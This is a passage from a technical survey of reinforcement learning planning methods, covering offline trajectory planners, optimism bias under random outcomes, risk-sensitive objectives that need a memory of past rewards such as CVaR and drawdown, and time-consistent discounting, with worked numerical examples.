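Zhan, Zhu and Xu (2021), in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning*, argue that staying so close to the records is too restrictive, because a model may predict well even in some situations that the records rarely cover. Their planner still starts from cloned behaviour, but it samples more widely around it and prefers actions with high learned values. It then compares the predictions of three separately trained models and discards rollouts on which they disagree too much at any step, though it always keeps at least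 a fifth. Pruning therefore depends on how uncertain the models' predictions are rather than on how far a plan departs from the operator's recorded actions.

The new planner beat MBOP's published scores on 10 of 12 sets of records for three simulated robots. Some gains were large, such as 81 against 41 for Walker2d with mediocre records, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. But on Hopper with mediocre records it scored 32 against 49, and two of the 10 wins were by 0.3 points or less. Zhan and colleagues also chose the amount of noise separately for each set of records.

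Their tests on one task show how much that choice can change the result. Raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.5 improved the scores, but raising it to 1.0 ruined them, because most rollouts were then unreliable and the planner had to keep some anyway. A middle value also worked best for the limit on disagreement: 2 worked better than 0.1, which excluded too many useful plans, or 10, which let in too many bad ones.

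### Models that generate whole plans

A planner can use a single model for both behaviour and environment. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) describes one such model, the Trajectory Transformer, which treats states, actions and rewards as one sequence and learns to predict the next item, as a language model predicts the next word. It plans with beam search, extending several partial sequences at once and repeatedly keeping the most promising. Because the model learned from recorded actions, the sequences it generates tend to resemble recorded behaviour. Janner reports that it matched or outperformed the best earlier methods on standard locomotion datasets, and that its errors grew more slowly over long rollouts than those of a conventional model.

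Diffuser, a system by Janner and colleagues, generates all the steps of a plan together. It starts with random numbers for every state and action and removes the noise in stages, using a network trained on recorded trajectories. At each stage, the program uses a second network to estimate which small changes would raise the total reward, shifts the plan in that direction, and resets the plan's first state to the agent's current state. The agent then uses the finished plan for model-predictive control.

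Diffuser draws trajectories τ from a distribution proportional to p(τ)h(τ), where p models the recorded trajectories and h expresses the objective. If h is the exponential of the total reward, this distribution is p\* with β = 1. The same trained p can be used for several objectives. However, Diffuser is less flexible than the cross-entropy method because it follows gradients, so h has to change smoothly. For example, a bonus for finishing before noon has zero gradient for a plan that finishes at two, so Diffuser can't use it to improve that plan.

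### Optimism about luck

The formula for p\* assumed that a plan always has the same result. When outcomes are partly random, the probability of a recorded trajectory is the probability that the reference policy would take those actions multiplied by the probability that the environment would respond as it did. Weighting whole trajectories by exp(score/β) changes both probabilities, even though the agent controls only its actions.

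Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a single choice. Action A brings 10 or −10 with equal probability, and action B brings 6 or 4. B is better on average, by 5 to 0, and also in the worst case. If the records come from a policy that picks at random, each of the four outcomes makes up a quarter of them. Weighting them at β = 1 gives:

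| Action | Reward | Share of records | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 25% | 98.0% |
| A | −10 | 25% | 0.0% |
| B | 6 | 25% | 1.8% |
| B | 4 | 25% | 0.2% |

An agent that draws its plan from the weighted trajectories picks A 98% of the time and expects an average reward of 9.9. It actually gets 0.1, because the environment still gives −10 after half of its A choices.

The mistake amounts to a taste for risk. The total weight of an action is proportional to μ(action) × E[exp(S/β)], where the average is over what the environment may do. That is the same as scoring the action by

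β log E[exp(S/β)],

which is exponential utility with a positive λ of 1/β, whereas a cautious investor has a negative one. A gets 9.3 on this measure and B gets 5.4. Raising β weakens the bias, but it also weakens the influence of the rewards. At β = 10, B is finally ahead, with only 52% of the weight.

The correction is to let the agent reweight its own actions while leaving the environment's probabilities alone. For a single choice, the preferred policy is then

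π(action) ∝ μ(action) × exp(E[S]/β).

The average is now inside the exponential. A's weight is e⁰ and B's is e⁵, so the agent picks B 99% of the time. In longer tasks, the planner needs one model to propose actions and another to predict responses, and it must test each policy against several possible responses before scoring it. Ordinary value learning avoids the problem because the Bellman equation averages over next states before the agent chooses an action.

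Villaflor and colleagues built such a planner for simulated driving. One network represents up to 16 ways for the car to behave, such as following closely or keeping its distance. Another represents up to 16 ways for the traffic to respond. The planner simulates all of the up to 256 combinations and picks the behaviour whose worst return is highest. Separating the two networks removes the optimism, and taking the worst case is an additional choice that makes the planner more cautious. The planner could instead use the mean, variance or CVaR over the traffic responses, but any score of the return distribution requires the same separation.

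In Villaflor and colleagues' simplest test, a car follows another that brakes hard in half the trials and speeds away in the rest. The Decision Transformer predicts which action would lead to a requested return. When the researchers requested the highest return in the records, the car it controlled crashed every time the car ahead braked.

| Method | Average return | Trials without a crash |
|---|---|---|
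| Cloned behaviour | 58.0 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 28.5 | 50% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, bolder search | 67.3 | 92% |
| Separate policy and traffic models | 78.5 | 100% |

With its default settings, the Trajectory Transformer stayed so close to the recorded behaviour that it performed barely better than copying it. Loosening the search raised the return but caused some crashes. No setting of β can reliably fix this, because the penalty only limits how far the planner acts on overly optimistic predictions.

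The benefit was smaller in a more realistic town with dense traffic. The separated planner completed 96.3% of routes, the Trajectory Transformer 89.0% and cloned behaviour 95.3%. Implicit Q-learning, which learns cautious value estimates and does not plan, completed the most, 99.0%.

### Generative Trajectory Planning

*Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* (2026) introduces GTP, a planner that produces its own reference behaviour instead of taking it from someone else's records, as the planners above do. A diffusion model proposes lists of actions, and five learned models of the environment predict their results. The planner keeps the best lists, fixes their first action, adds some noise to the later actions and uses the diffusion model to denoise them. It scores the results, then fixes the second action, and so on. During training, the diffusion model learns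 to imitate the best plans, each weighted by exp(score/λ), so its proposals improve.

In an idealised form, each round of training multiplies the old probabilities by exp(S/λ), so n rounds have the same effect as a single round with β = λ/n. In the earlier example with λ = 1, the odd plan gets 6% of the weight after one round, 77% after two and over 99% after three. The method limits how fast behaviour changes but not how far it can go. If the predicted score of 9 is an error, only real experience can expose it. GTP may discover the error because it keeps acting in the environment and retraining its models, but an agent restricted to records cannot.

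The researchers trained GTP on five simulated walking and running tasks, with a million steps of experience in each. GTP had the highest average return in all five, although its lead on Ant, a four-legged robot, was only 7,369 to 7,339. The most informative baseline kept GTP's learned models and values but used the cross-entropy method with bell-curve proposals.

| Task | Cross-entropy method | GTP |
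|---|---|---|
| Hopper return | 2,437 | 3,525 |
| Walker2d return | 288 | 5,546 |
| HalfCheetah return | 7,293 | 13,944 |
| Pushing an object, success | 78% | 100% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, from images | 33% | 99% |

Better proposals evidently help a lot. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because models trained on the data that GTP collects would be least accurate for unfamiliar plans drawn from a bell curve.

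Removing other parts of the system also lowered its return on Walker2d, which was 5,546 with every part in place. The return fell to 1,998 with one environment model instead of five, and to 3,177 when the system picked the best of a single batch of proposals without refining them step by step. It fell furthest, to 1,652, without the procedure that adjusts good plans towards higher predicted scores and adds some randomness. Reweighting cannot bring back a plan whose probability has reached zero, so without new variations the diffusion model keeps reproducing its own plans.

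GTP can still exploit errors in its models. When acting, it scores each plan by the most favourable of the five predictions by default, which encourages exploration. On Ant, where a fall ends the trial, this favoured plans that scored well under one model but failed in practice. Using the median prediction to act and the lowest to train substantially improved performance.

### The cost of staying close

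A strong penalty preserves the reference policy's mistakes as well as its good choices. Suppose the workshop's records come from an owner who serviced a worn machine on only one morning in 100. At γ = 0.9, servicing is worth 28.1 and running 26.3. With β = 1, the agent services a worn machine only 6% of the time, even though its estimates of both values are correct. β has to fall to about 0.4 before the agent is more likely to service the machine than to run it, and at that setting the agent also acts more readily on differences in estimated value that are due to errors.

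No single β is right for every decision, because the penalty depends on how rare an action is, not on how accurately the model predicts its effects. Servicing is rare because the earlier owner neglected the machine, but a few dozen examples would be enough to learn that it costs 1 and leaves the machine in good order. Pruning by model disagreement, as Zhan and colleagues do, suits this case better, but it fails if all the models make the same mistake.

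Staying close to the reference also limits how far the objective can be changed. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold could steer their four-legged robot in new directions by changing the score, but the clone and the learned returns still biased it towards moving forwards, as it had in the recorded data. Zhan and colleagues got HalfCheetah to both run and jump by rewarding height, and it jumped better when they also relearned the values for the new reward.

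GTP's diffusion model is tied even more closely to one objective, since it learns from plans that maximise a discounted sum with γ = 0.99. After training on a pick-and-place task, it succeeded in 99% of trials with a single proposal and no search. This was four times as fast as the full planner, but the model's proposals reflect the discounted objective, so a designer who wanted a different one would probably have to retrain the model.

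## The case for giving ordinary reinforcement learning a memory of past rewards

After a real attempt at a task, a robot has a complete reward trajectory, just as a planner does after a rollout. It can then calculate the lowest reward, the drawdown or any other trajectory score f. According to the third position, the freedom to choose an objective comes from judging whole trajectories, and simulation is only one way to obtain them. An agent can learn directly from complete episodes. It can also keep a summary of past rewards and use ordinary value learning to pursue f one step at a time.

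### Learning from complete episodes

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters of a policy π in whichever direction raises its expected score. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the environment's probabilities for each response. Only the policy's probabilities depend on the parameters. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of the expected score becomes

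∇E[f] = E[f(r1, ..., rH) × (∇log π(a1|s1) + ... + ∇log π(aH|sH))].

The agent runs episodes, calculates the expression in the square brackets for each and averages the results. This method needs no model and no value function, and f can have jumps because the formula never differentiates f. The basic algorithm of this type is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It makes every action in a high-scoring episode more likely, including the bad ones.

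The drawback is that the gradient estimates are noisy. For example, a policy with one parameter might choose once per episode between two equally likely actions with scores of 101 and 99, where ∇log π is 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the other. Each episode then gives an estimate of either 50.5 or −49.5, while the true gradient is 0.5. The agent would need about 10,000 episodes to bring the typical error down to the size of the gradient. If it subtracts a baseline of 100 from both scores, every episode gives exactly 0.5. The baseline doesn't bias the estimate, because ∇log π averages to zero.

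But a baseline cannot remove the noise from an episode's other actions. If the agent makes 100 such choices, each adding 1 or −1 to the total, the gradient for any one choice is still 0.5, but the noise around it has a standard deviation of about 5. The number of episodes needed for a given precision grows in proportion to the number of choices.

When f is a sum, the agent can ignore rewards that arrived before an action, because the action cannot have affected them. For other choices of f, the effect of future rewards on the score may depend on past ones. The agent can still subtract f(r1, ..., rt), the score of the rewards received before the action, as a baseline, because it knows this value before it acts. This leaves the change in the score from that moment on.

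The amount of noise depends on f, and some scores are easier to learn than the sum. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* compared two versions of REINFORCE in a toy task where an agent takes ten steps along a line and each position has a cost. To reach the lowest cost, the agent has to pass through higher-cost positions. One version maximised the reduction in cost by the final step, and the other maximised the reduction at whichever step had the lowest cost. The researchers periodically paused training and ran 1,000 episodes with a fixed policy to measure the noise. Early in training, scoring by the lowest-cost step gave gradients that were much less noisy relative to their size, and the agent learned faster. The two gradients also pointed in somewhat different directions, so lower noise only partly explains the faster learning.

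### Rewarding each change in the score

The same paper shows how to use any standard reinforcement learning method, including those that bootstrap. After each step, the agent receives the change in f as its reward:

r′t = f(r1, ..., rt) − f(r1, ..., r(t−1)).

The adapted reward for the first step is f(r1). Summing the adapted rewards cancels the intermediate scores and leaves only f(r1, ..., rH), so maximising the expected sum maximises the expected value of f. Since an adapted reward depends on earlier rewards, the agent adds a summary of them, h, to its state. This summary must contain enough information to calculate the next adapted reward and to update h.

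If f is the lowest reward, h is the lowest reward so far. After the first step, the adapted reward is min(0, r − h), so the agent loses something only when it sets a new low. Five days in the workshop might go like this:

| Day | Reward | Lowest so far | Adapted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −10 | −9 |
| 5 | 4 | −10 | 0 |

The adapted rewards add up to −10, the lowest reward of the five days.

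A two-step example from the paper shows why the agent needs h when the objective is the minimum of the rewards. The first reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 nine times in ten and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble is better, because taking the 0 would certainly lower the minimum. After −1, taking the 0 is better, because it leaves the minimum at −1, while the gamble might lower it to −2. An agent that remembers the first reward gets an average minimum of −0.15, compared with −0.2 for always gambling and −0.5 for always taking the 0. An earlier method without this memory learned to always take the 0.

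The augmented process is an ordinary MDP, so the guarantees for standard algorithms still apply, but its state space is larger. The workshop has only three possible rewards, so remembering the lowest one at most triples the number of states, but a running total could take hundreds of values. The cancellation also requires γ = 1. If a learning algorithm discounts the adapted rewards at 0.99, a fall of 9 in the minimum at step 100 counts as a fall of only 3.3, and the agent no longer maximises the expected minimum.

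### Longer and shorter summaries

For the Sharpe ratio, h contains three numbers: the average gain so far, the average squared gain and the number of periods. Suppose a fund gains 2, then 4, then 6. After two months, the average gain is 3 and the average square is 10, which gives a standard deviation of 1 and a ratio of 3. After the third month, the average gain is 4 and the average square is about 18.7, so the ratio falls to about 2.4 and the adapted reward is negative. The mapping thus reproduces the Sharpe ratio's faults, in this case by penalizing the best month so far. Maximum drawdown also needs only three numbers: current wealth, peak wealth and the worst fall so far.

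The agent can always summarize its past rewards by storing every one, but this list grows with the length of the episode, so the agent may never meet the same augmented state twice. A summary of fixed size exists only if the agent can calculate f by updating a fixed number of quantities as each reward arrives. The median, for example, has no such summary. Almost any reward so far could still turn out to be the middle one, so the agent generally has to keep them all.

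Planners that sample whole rollouts avoid this problem because they calculate the median only at the end. An agent that uses policy gradients could do the same, though its best action may still depend on the full list of past rewards.

### Tests on landing craft and quantum circuits

In the paper's lunar-lander test, an agent steers a simulated spacecraft through random wind. It earns rewards for a safe landing and pays small penalties for using the engines. The researchers wanted to limit the craft's highest speed, as they might to avoid excessive heating, so they defined the objective as

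sum of rewards − c × highest speed.

The setting c determines how much speed matters. The usual workaround subtracts c times the squared speed at every step, which keeps the objective an ordinary sum. The researchers trained five agents for each value of c under both objectives with the PPO algorithm. The agents penalized for their highest speed consistently achieved a better trade-off between the original rewards and top speed.

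Here an exact trajectory score helped in practice, without a planner or a learned model. However, the alternative may not have been the best possible sum. Squared speed penalises a long flight at moderate speed, while a higher power would have concentrated the penalty on the fastest moments.

In other experiments, agents improved something step by step, and the researchers scored them by the best version reached at any point. When the task was to simplify diagrams of quantum processes, agents trained on the ordinary sum of rewards needed about twice as many steps to reach the same final performance as agents trained on the best version reached. The researchers attributed this to exploration, because the latter agents can make a diagram temporarily worse without losing anything. In five tasks of preparing quantum states, their average performance over the whole of training was between 3% and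 62% higher than with the sum. In five tasks of finding error-correcting codes, the two objectives differed by less than 0.3%.

Scoring by the best point can also slow learning. In episodes of many hundreds of steps, agents at first mostly increased the cost, so they received zero reward for nearly the whole episode and had little to learn from. The portfolio agents trained on the exact Sharpe ratio also lost their advantage outside the training years.

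### Which objectives need a memory

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, identified which objectives an agent can optimise by dynamic programming without any memory of past rewards. They consider undiscounted tasks of fixed length, and objectives that score the distribution of total reward with a function K. The agent may store the full distribution of future returns for each state (distributional reinforcement learning). Working backwards, the agent picks the action whose distribution has the highest K. They prove that, among continuous scores, this method is guaranteed to find the best policy only for the mean, exponential utilities, and scores that rank plans in the same way as one of these.

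The proof rests on two things that the agent does not know when it chooses. The first is what would have happened if chance had led it to another state. Its preference between two distributions must therefore not change when both are mixed with a third. CVaR, the average over the worst outcomes, fails this test. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the score is the average over the worst half of outcomes. A certain 0 scores 0, which beats the −1 scored by a coin toss between −1 and 2. Now suppose that another coin toss decides whether the agent gets its choice or a certain 2. Choosing the certain 0 still scores 0, but choosing the gamble scores 0.5, so the preference reverses. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a continuous K that passes the test must rank plans by E[f(G)],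 the expected value of some function f of the total G.

The agent also does not know how much reward it has already received, so adding the same amount to every outcome must not change its preference. If f is the square root, a guaranteed reward of 4 is better than a coin toss between 0 and 10, because the expected value of f is 2 for the guaranteed reward and about 1.6 for the coin toss. If the agent already has 100, the coin toss is slightly better, at 10.24 compared with 10.20. Preferences stay the same for every past total only if f(x + c) = a f(x) + b for all x, where a and b may depend on c. The only continuous functions with this property are linear or exponential.

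Koenig and colleagues had already pointed out that exponential utility needs no memory. The theorem adds that storing whole distributions does not let an agent optimize any more objectives without memory. Distributions are still useful for evaluating a given policy. Marthe and colleagues tested this on a chain of 70 coin-toss rewards, storing each distribution as 1,000 points, and the approximate distributions were about twice as accurate as their bound guaranteed. An agent can estimate a policy's CVaR from these distributions, but without a memory of past rewards it cannot use them to find the policy with the best CVaR.

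Patton and colleagues approximated exponential utility as mean + (λ/2) × variance, which is exact when returns are normally distributed. (Marthe and colleagues omit the factor of 1/2.) Discounting removes even exponential utilities from the list, because the agent would have to scale λ down at each step to match the shrinking weight of later rewards.

### Keeping a running total

Adding the total so far to the state avoids the second limitation. Ávila Pires and colleagues call this total the stock, and they credit Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with introducing it in 2011 as a way of maximising CVaR. The stock starts at a number c0 that the designer chooses, and after each reward r the agent updates it to

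c′ = (c + r)/γ.

With γ = 1, the agent adds each reward to the stock. With discounting, it then divides the result by γ to keep the stock on the same scale as future rewards. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the designer wants a discounted return of exactly 1, so the stock starts at −1. If the first step gives no reward, the stock becomes −1 / 0.5 = −2. A reward of 2 on the next step brings the total to zero, and its discounted value from the starting point is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

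The objective applies to c + G, the stock plus the return still to come. The agent learns a distribution of G for each combination of state and stock, and picks the action that scores best under the objective. In tasks of fixed length without discounting, this method finds the best policy for every expected-utility objective, including one that uses the square root. Three conditions determine how far the method extends beyond that case.

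Indifference to mixtures requires that if one policy's outcomes are at least as good as another's from every state and stock (the memory of past rewards), they are still at least as good when the state and stock are chosen at random. Every expected utility meets this condition, but a score for how closely the distribution of returns matches a 50:50 split between 0 and 1 does not. A certain 0 and a certain 1 match equally badly, while a coin toss between them matches perfectly. Under such a score, the agent cannot judge what to do in one state without knowing what it would do in the others.

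The objective must be indifferent to γ, meaning that multiplying every outcome by γ must not change their ranking. Suppose the score is the probability that stock plus return exceeds 10. Guaranteed outcomes of 11 and 12 both score 1, but multiplying them by γ = 0.9 gives 9.9 and 10.8, and only the second still exceeds 10. The designer can avoid this problem by starting the stock at −10 and maximising the probability that stock plus return exceeds 0, because multiplying by γ never changes the sign of the sum.

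Lipschitz continuity requires that a change in the outcomes changes the score by no more than a fixed multiple of that change. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this condition for discounted tasks that never end. In their counterexample, an agent can wait and earn nothing, or take a reward of 1 and finish. Its score is the probability of a positive return. Waiting one step and then taking the reward also gives a positive return, so waiting ties with taking the reward now. If the agent breaks the tie in favour of waiting, it does so at every step and never takes the reward. An ordinary discounted sum would prevent this because each delay would lower the score.

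If either of the first two conditions fails, then in some tasks an agent that knows the best return distribution and picks the best-scoring action at every step still ends up with a worse policy. It is not known whether endless tasks strictly need the third condition. The score −x², for example, is continuous but changes too fast at large values to meet it, and nobody has shown whether the method fails for that score.

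CVaR does not meet the first condition, but a search over starting stocks makes it manageable. For the worst fraction τ of outcomes,

CVaR = max over c0 of [−c0 + (1/τ) E[min(c0 + G, 0)]].

If the possible returns are 2, 6, 8 and 10, all equally likely, and τ = ½, the worst half averages 4. With a starting stock of c0 = −6, only the return of 2 falls short, by 4, so the average shortfall is 1 and the formula gives 6 − 2 × 1 = 4. Starting stocks of −2 and −10 give lower values, 2 and 3. For any fixed c0, the expectation in the formula is an ordinary expected utility. The agent can therefore learn the best policy for every starting stock and then pick the stock that gives the formula its highest value.

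For expected utilities, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the agent can use changes in f(c) as ordinary rewards instead of learning distributions, if f meets the conditions and the resulting rewards are not too extreme. With γ = 1, this is the same mapping as before, with the running total as the summary. Learning distributions adds a few objectives in tasks of fixed length. One example is a score of 1 if the return can never be negative and 0 otherwise, which makes any risk of a loss equally unacceptable. The stock records only totals, so an agent whose objective depends on its lowest reward or its drawdown needs a different summary.

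### One agent with many targets

To test the idea, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN (pronounced "din"), a standard deep learning agent adapted so that its network also takes the stock as input. In a small grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, the agent had to achieve a discounted return as close as possible to a requested value. To request a different value, the researchers changed only the starting stock.

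| Requested return | Average return |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.95 |
| 3 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1.01 |
| −2 | −1.85 |
| −8 | −7.87 |

These are averages over 30 separately trained agents, each of which handled every request. Some of the gaps arise because rewards of 2 and −1, slightly discounted, cannot add up to exactly the requested number. When the researchers asked agents to repeat returns they had already achieved, the error was always below 0.031. In a version with γ = 0.5, the agents produced smaller returns by waiting before collecting the reward.

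Another grid had a safe exit worth 1 and an exit worth 3 behind squares that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The same trained agent took the safe exit when the researchers set a small τ, and took the risky one more often as they raised τ. It sometimes reached neither exit. The researchers explain that estimation errors could make all actions look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Because the update divides by γ, a negative stock then kept getting more negative until no available reward could make up for it.

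The hardest grid task required agents to finish quickly and collect at least a set amount of reward on the way. The agents roughly did this, but inefficiently. When the required amount was 1, they took 11.6 steps on average, while the best policy needs at most 8. In the Atari game Pong, a single trained agent could reach various specific scores within a range, and the starting stock again set the target.

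Most of these tasks are very small, and the agents worked well only within limits the researchers had prepared for. Training with random starting stocks was essential, because an agent that always started from zero would have had little practice pursuing other targets.

### Discounts that change over time

*Decoupling Time and Risk* extends the stock to discount weights that don't have to shrink by a constant factor. If a reward after t steps has weight d(t), the agent divides the stock by d(t + 1)/d(t) at each step instead of by γ. Because that ratio can vary, the agent also needs to know how many steps have passed. In tasks of fixed length, it can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. The method no longer needs indifference to γ, because the agent scales each outcome back to its value at the start before scoring it.

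This allows a larger family of risk measures that combine an expected utility with a search over a starting stock, including CVaR, exponential utility and the mean minus a variance penalty. The variance penalty belongs to this family because the variance of G is the smallest possible value of E[(G − m)²] over all numbers m. In Bowling and colleagues' two-step example, an agent working backwards with a variance penalty missed the best plan. With m = 1, the agent instead maximises the average of G − 3(G − 1)². If its first reward was 0, choosing 1 scores 1 and choosing 0 scores −3. If its first reward was 1, choosing 0 scores 1 and choosing 1 scores −1. It therefore picks the opposite of the first reward in both cases, which is the best plan.

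Tasks without an end are harder. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, the weights fall quickly at first and then ever more slowly. The ratio between successive weights approaches 1, and the shrinking of errors that makes value estimates settle disappears. The paper's solution is to apply the chosen discounting and risk measure up to some horizon, then switch to the ordinary expected sum with a fixed γ, much as a planner with a learned terminal value does. For exponential utility with caution β, the loss from ignoring risk after the switch is at most

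d² β Δ² / 8,

where d is the discount weight at the horizon and Δ is the range of possible returns. With d = 0.1, β = 0.1 and Δ = 20, this is 0.05.

The researchers tested hyperbolic discounting on 50 Atari games, comparing a policy that accounted for the time since the start with an earlier method that treated every moment as the start. The policy that used elapsed time did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Each method had only three training runs per game, and those runs were shorter than usual. The researchers did not set out to beat agents with a fixed γ, so the result shows how to handle hyperbolic discounting but is not a reason to choose it.

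In a simulated savings problem, an agent could pay 100 for a goal halfway through or 150 for one at the end that was worth twice as much. It was considerably more likely to buy the earlier goal with hyperbolic discounting than with a fixed γ. The difference was smaller for risk-averse agents because they tended to buy a goal as soon as they could afford one.

### Choosing the objective before training

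All these methods need to know the objective before or during training. An agent trained to maximise its lowest reward has learned values for that objective, and its summary doesn't include drawdown. If its owner starts to care about drawdown, the agent needs a new summary, new adapted rewards and retraining. In the lunar-lander test, even changing the weight c required new agents. A planner with an adequate model can use the new objective for its next decision.

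Making the starting stock an input reduces this disadvantage, because the owner of a trained agent can then change its target return, or how much of the worst tail it considers, without further training. A designer could probably train an agent with the weight c as an input in the same way. But each input covers only a family of objectives chosen in advance, and the agent has to train across the whole range.

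An agent that has learned and stored the return distributions of several policies can also reuse them under a new K, by scoring all the policies and following the one that scores best from its current state and stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, under their conditions, this combined policy is at least as good as any stored one. It may still be far from the best possible policy. For example, if none of the stored policies ever services a worn machine, the agent cannot discover that behaviour by choosing among them.

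*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Generalized Occupancy Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) goes further by separating what an agent learns from any particular reward function. The agent learns from recorded experience which long-term outcomes are possible from each state and which action leads towards each. It describes an outcome by discounted sums of many features of the states along the way. If a new reward is a weighted sum of those features, the agent can calculate the return of every outcome it has learned and pursue the best, without planning step by step or training again.

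Zhu and colleagues' method assumes a deterministic environment, and it adapts more readily to new rewards than to new ways of combining them. For example, an agent cannot calculate the worst day's profit from a discounted sum of daily profits. To maximise the worst day's profit, their agent would have to learn a different description of each outcome, whereas a planner can calculate that profit from its rollouts.

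## Whether the agent keeps to its plan

Under model-predictive control, an agent makes a new plan at every step and discards the old one. Its objective is time-consistent if, when nothing unexpected happens, each new plan continues the previous one. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define this for agents whose objective is a weighted sum of rewards. In every environment, and after every history the agent could reach, the best action under its original weights must also be the best under its present weights.

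The expected discounted sum with a fixed γ meets this condition, but many other objectives do not. Small examples show why.

### Rewards that come closer

Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 10 after three steps and a reward of 16 after five. It weights each reward by 1/(1 + delay), a simple form of hyperbolic discounting.

| Steps since the first plan | Value of the 10 | Value of the 16 |
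|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | **2.67** |
| 1 | **3.33** | 3.2 |
| 2 | **5** | 4 |
| 3 | **10** | 5.33 |

The agent first plans to wait for the 16. One step later it prefers the 10, and at step three it takes the 10, although it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter cite experiments in which many people behaved the same way. They preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow.

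With a fixed γ, the two values are 10γ³ and 16γ⁵ at first. Each step divides both by γ, so their order never changes. The agent waits for the 16 if γ is above about 0.79 and takes the 10 if γ is below that. *On Time-Consistent Solution to Time-Inconsistent Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2017) traces this to the fact that the exponential weight for a long delay is the product of the weights for its parts. For example, 0.9⁵ equals 0.9³ × 0.9². Hyperbolic weights lack this property, since the weight for a delay of five is 1/6, while the weights for delays of three and two multiply to 1/12.

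Lattimore and Hutter credit the economist Robert Strotz with showing in 1955 that geometric weights, the powers of a single γ, are the only time-consistent ones if weights depend only on delay. Their own theorem also covers weights that change as the agent gets older. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The weights are time-consistent exactly when

d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t)

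for every t from k onwards, where α(k) does not depend on t. If this holds, the agent at step k has merely multiplied every plan's score by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If it fails, the ratio between two later weights has changed, and there are two rewards whose order changes with it, such as the 10 and the 16.

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If weights depend only on delay, then d(2, t + 1) = d(1, t), so the theorem gives d(1, t) = α(2) × d(1, t + 1). Each weight is therefore the same multiple of the one before it.

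Under the theorem, designers have more freedom than Strotz's result suggests, because they can attach any weights to fixed dates. If the agent uses 1/(1 + t), with t counted from the start of the task, it still compares 2.5 with 2.67 at step three and waits for the reward of 16. The reversal in the table happens because the agent resets t to zero whenever it replans. A planner that ignores all rewards before a particular Friday is also consistent, as long as that date stays the same when it replans.

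However, if the clock never restarts, an agent that starts out impatient grows more patient over time. After 100 steps the next two weights are 1/101 and 1/102, so the agent is almost perfectly patient. A designer who wants the same impatience throughout an endless task has to use a fixed γ.

### A window that moves with the agent

By the agent's first objective, taking the 10 instead of the 16 is worse by only 0.17. But replanning can also leave an agent with no reward at all. Suppose it may take a prize once, and the prize is worth n after n steps of waiting. A planner that maximises the plain sum of rewards over the next H steps will plan to take the prize at the last step in its window, when it is worth most. One step later the window has moved, and the best plan is again to wait until the last step. If H is at least 2, the planner never takes the prize.

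With γ = 0.9, waiting one more step is better only if 0.9(n + 1) > n, which means n < 9. At n = 9 the two options tie, so the agent collects the prize then, or one step later if it breaks the tie in favour of waiting. A two-step window is enough to get this right. A plain sum also works if the window has a fixed end, so with a deadline at step 20, the agent takes the prize at step 20.

Lattimore and Hutter's version avoids a possible objection to prizes that grow without limit, which is that a plain sum over an endless future then has no best plan. Their prizes are worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and never reach 1. An agent that looks two steps ahead still waits forever and gets nothing, although it could have taken 1/2 at once. An agent with γ = 0.9 takes the third prize, 3/4.

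Model-predictive control normally uses a moving window, so this case matters to its users, though it may be uncommon in practice. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth and rarely seem to have this problem, presumably because few games reward endless delay in this way.

They also prove that the loss is small when the weights change little from step to step. Measured by the agent's first objective, the loss is at most the sum of certain differences between the weights the agent uses at different times. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner uses γ = 0.9 but ignores rewards more than 50 steps away, the bound is about 0.1, out of a possible total of 10. With a window of ten steps, the bound is about 7, which guarantees very little. An accurate terminal value would also help, by estimating the rewards beyond the window.

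### The lowest of two rewards

An agent can also choose badly if it forgets earlier rewards. In the two-step example from *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives 1 or −1, then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that usually gives 1 but sometimes −2. Its objective is the expected minimum of the two rewards.

| Second choice | Average minimum after 1 | Average minimum after −1 | Overall |
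|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always gamble | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Gamble after 1, safe after −1 | 0.7 | −1 | **−0.15** |

An open-loop planner can choose only from the first two rows, so its best plan scores −0.2, whereas a closed-loop planner can also choose the third.

An agent that replans sees the first reward before making its second choice, but here this improves its score only if it includes that reward when comparing its options. If it scores only the rewards still to come, it compares an average of 0.7 for the gamble with 0 for the safe option, so it gambles every time and still scores −0.2, like the open-loop planner. If it includes the first reward, then after −1 the gamble scores −1.1 and the safe option −1, so it chooses the safe option and raises its overall score to −0.15.

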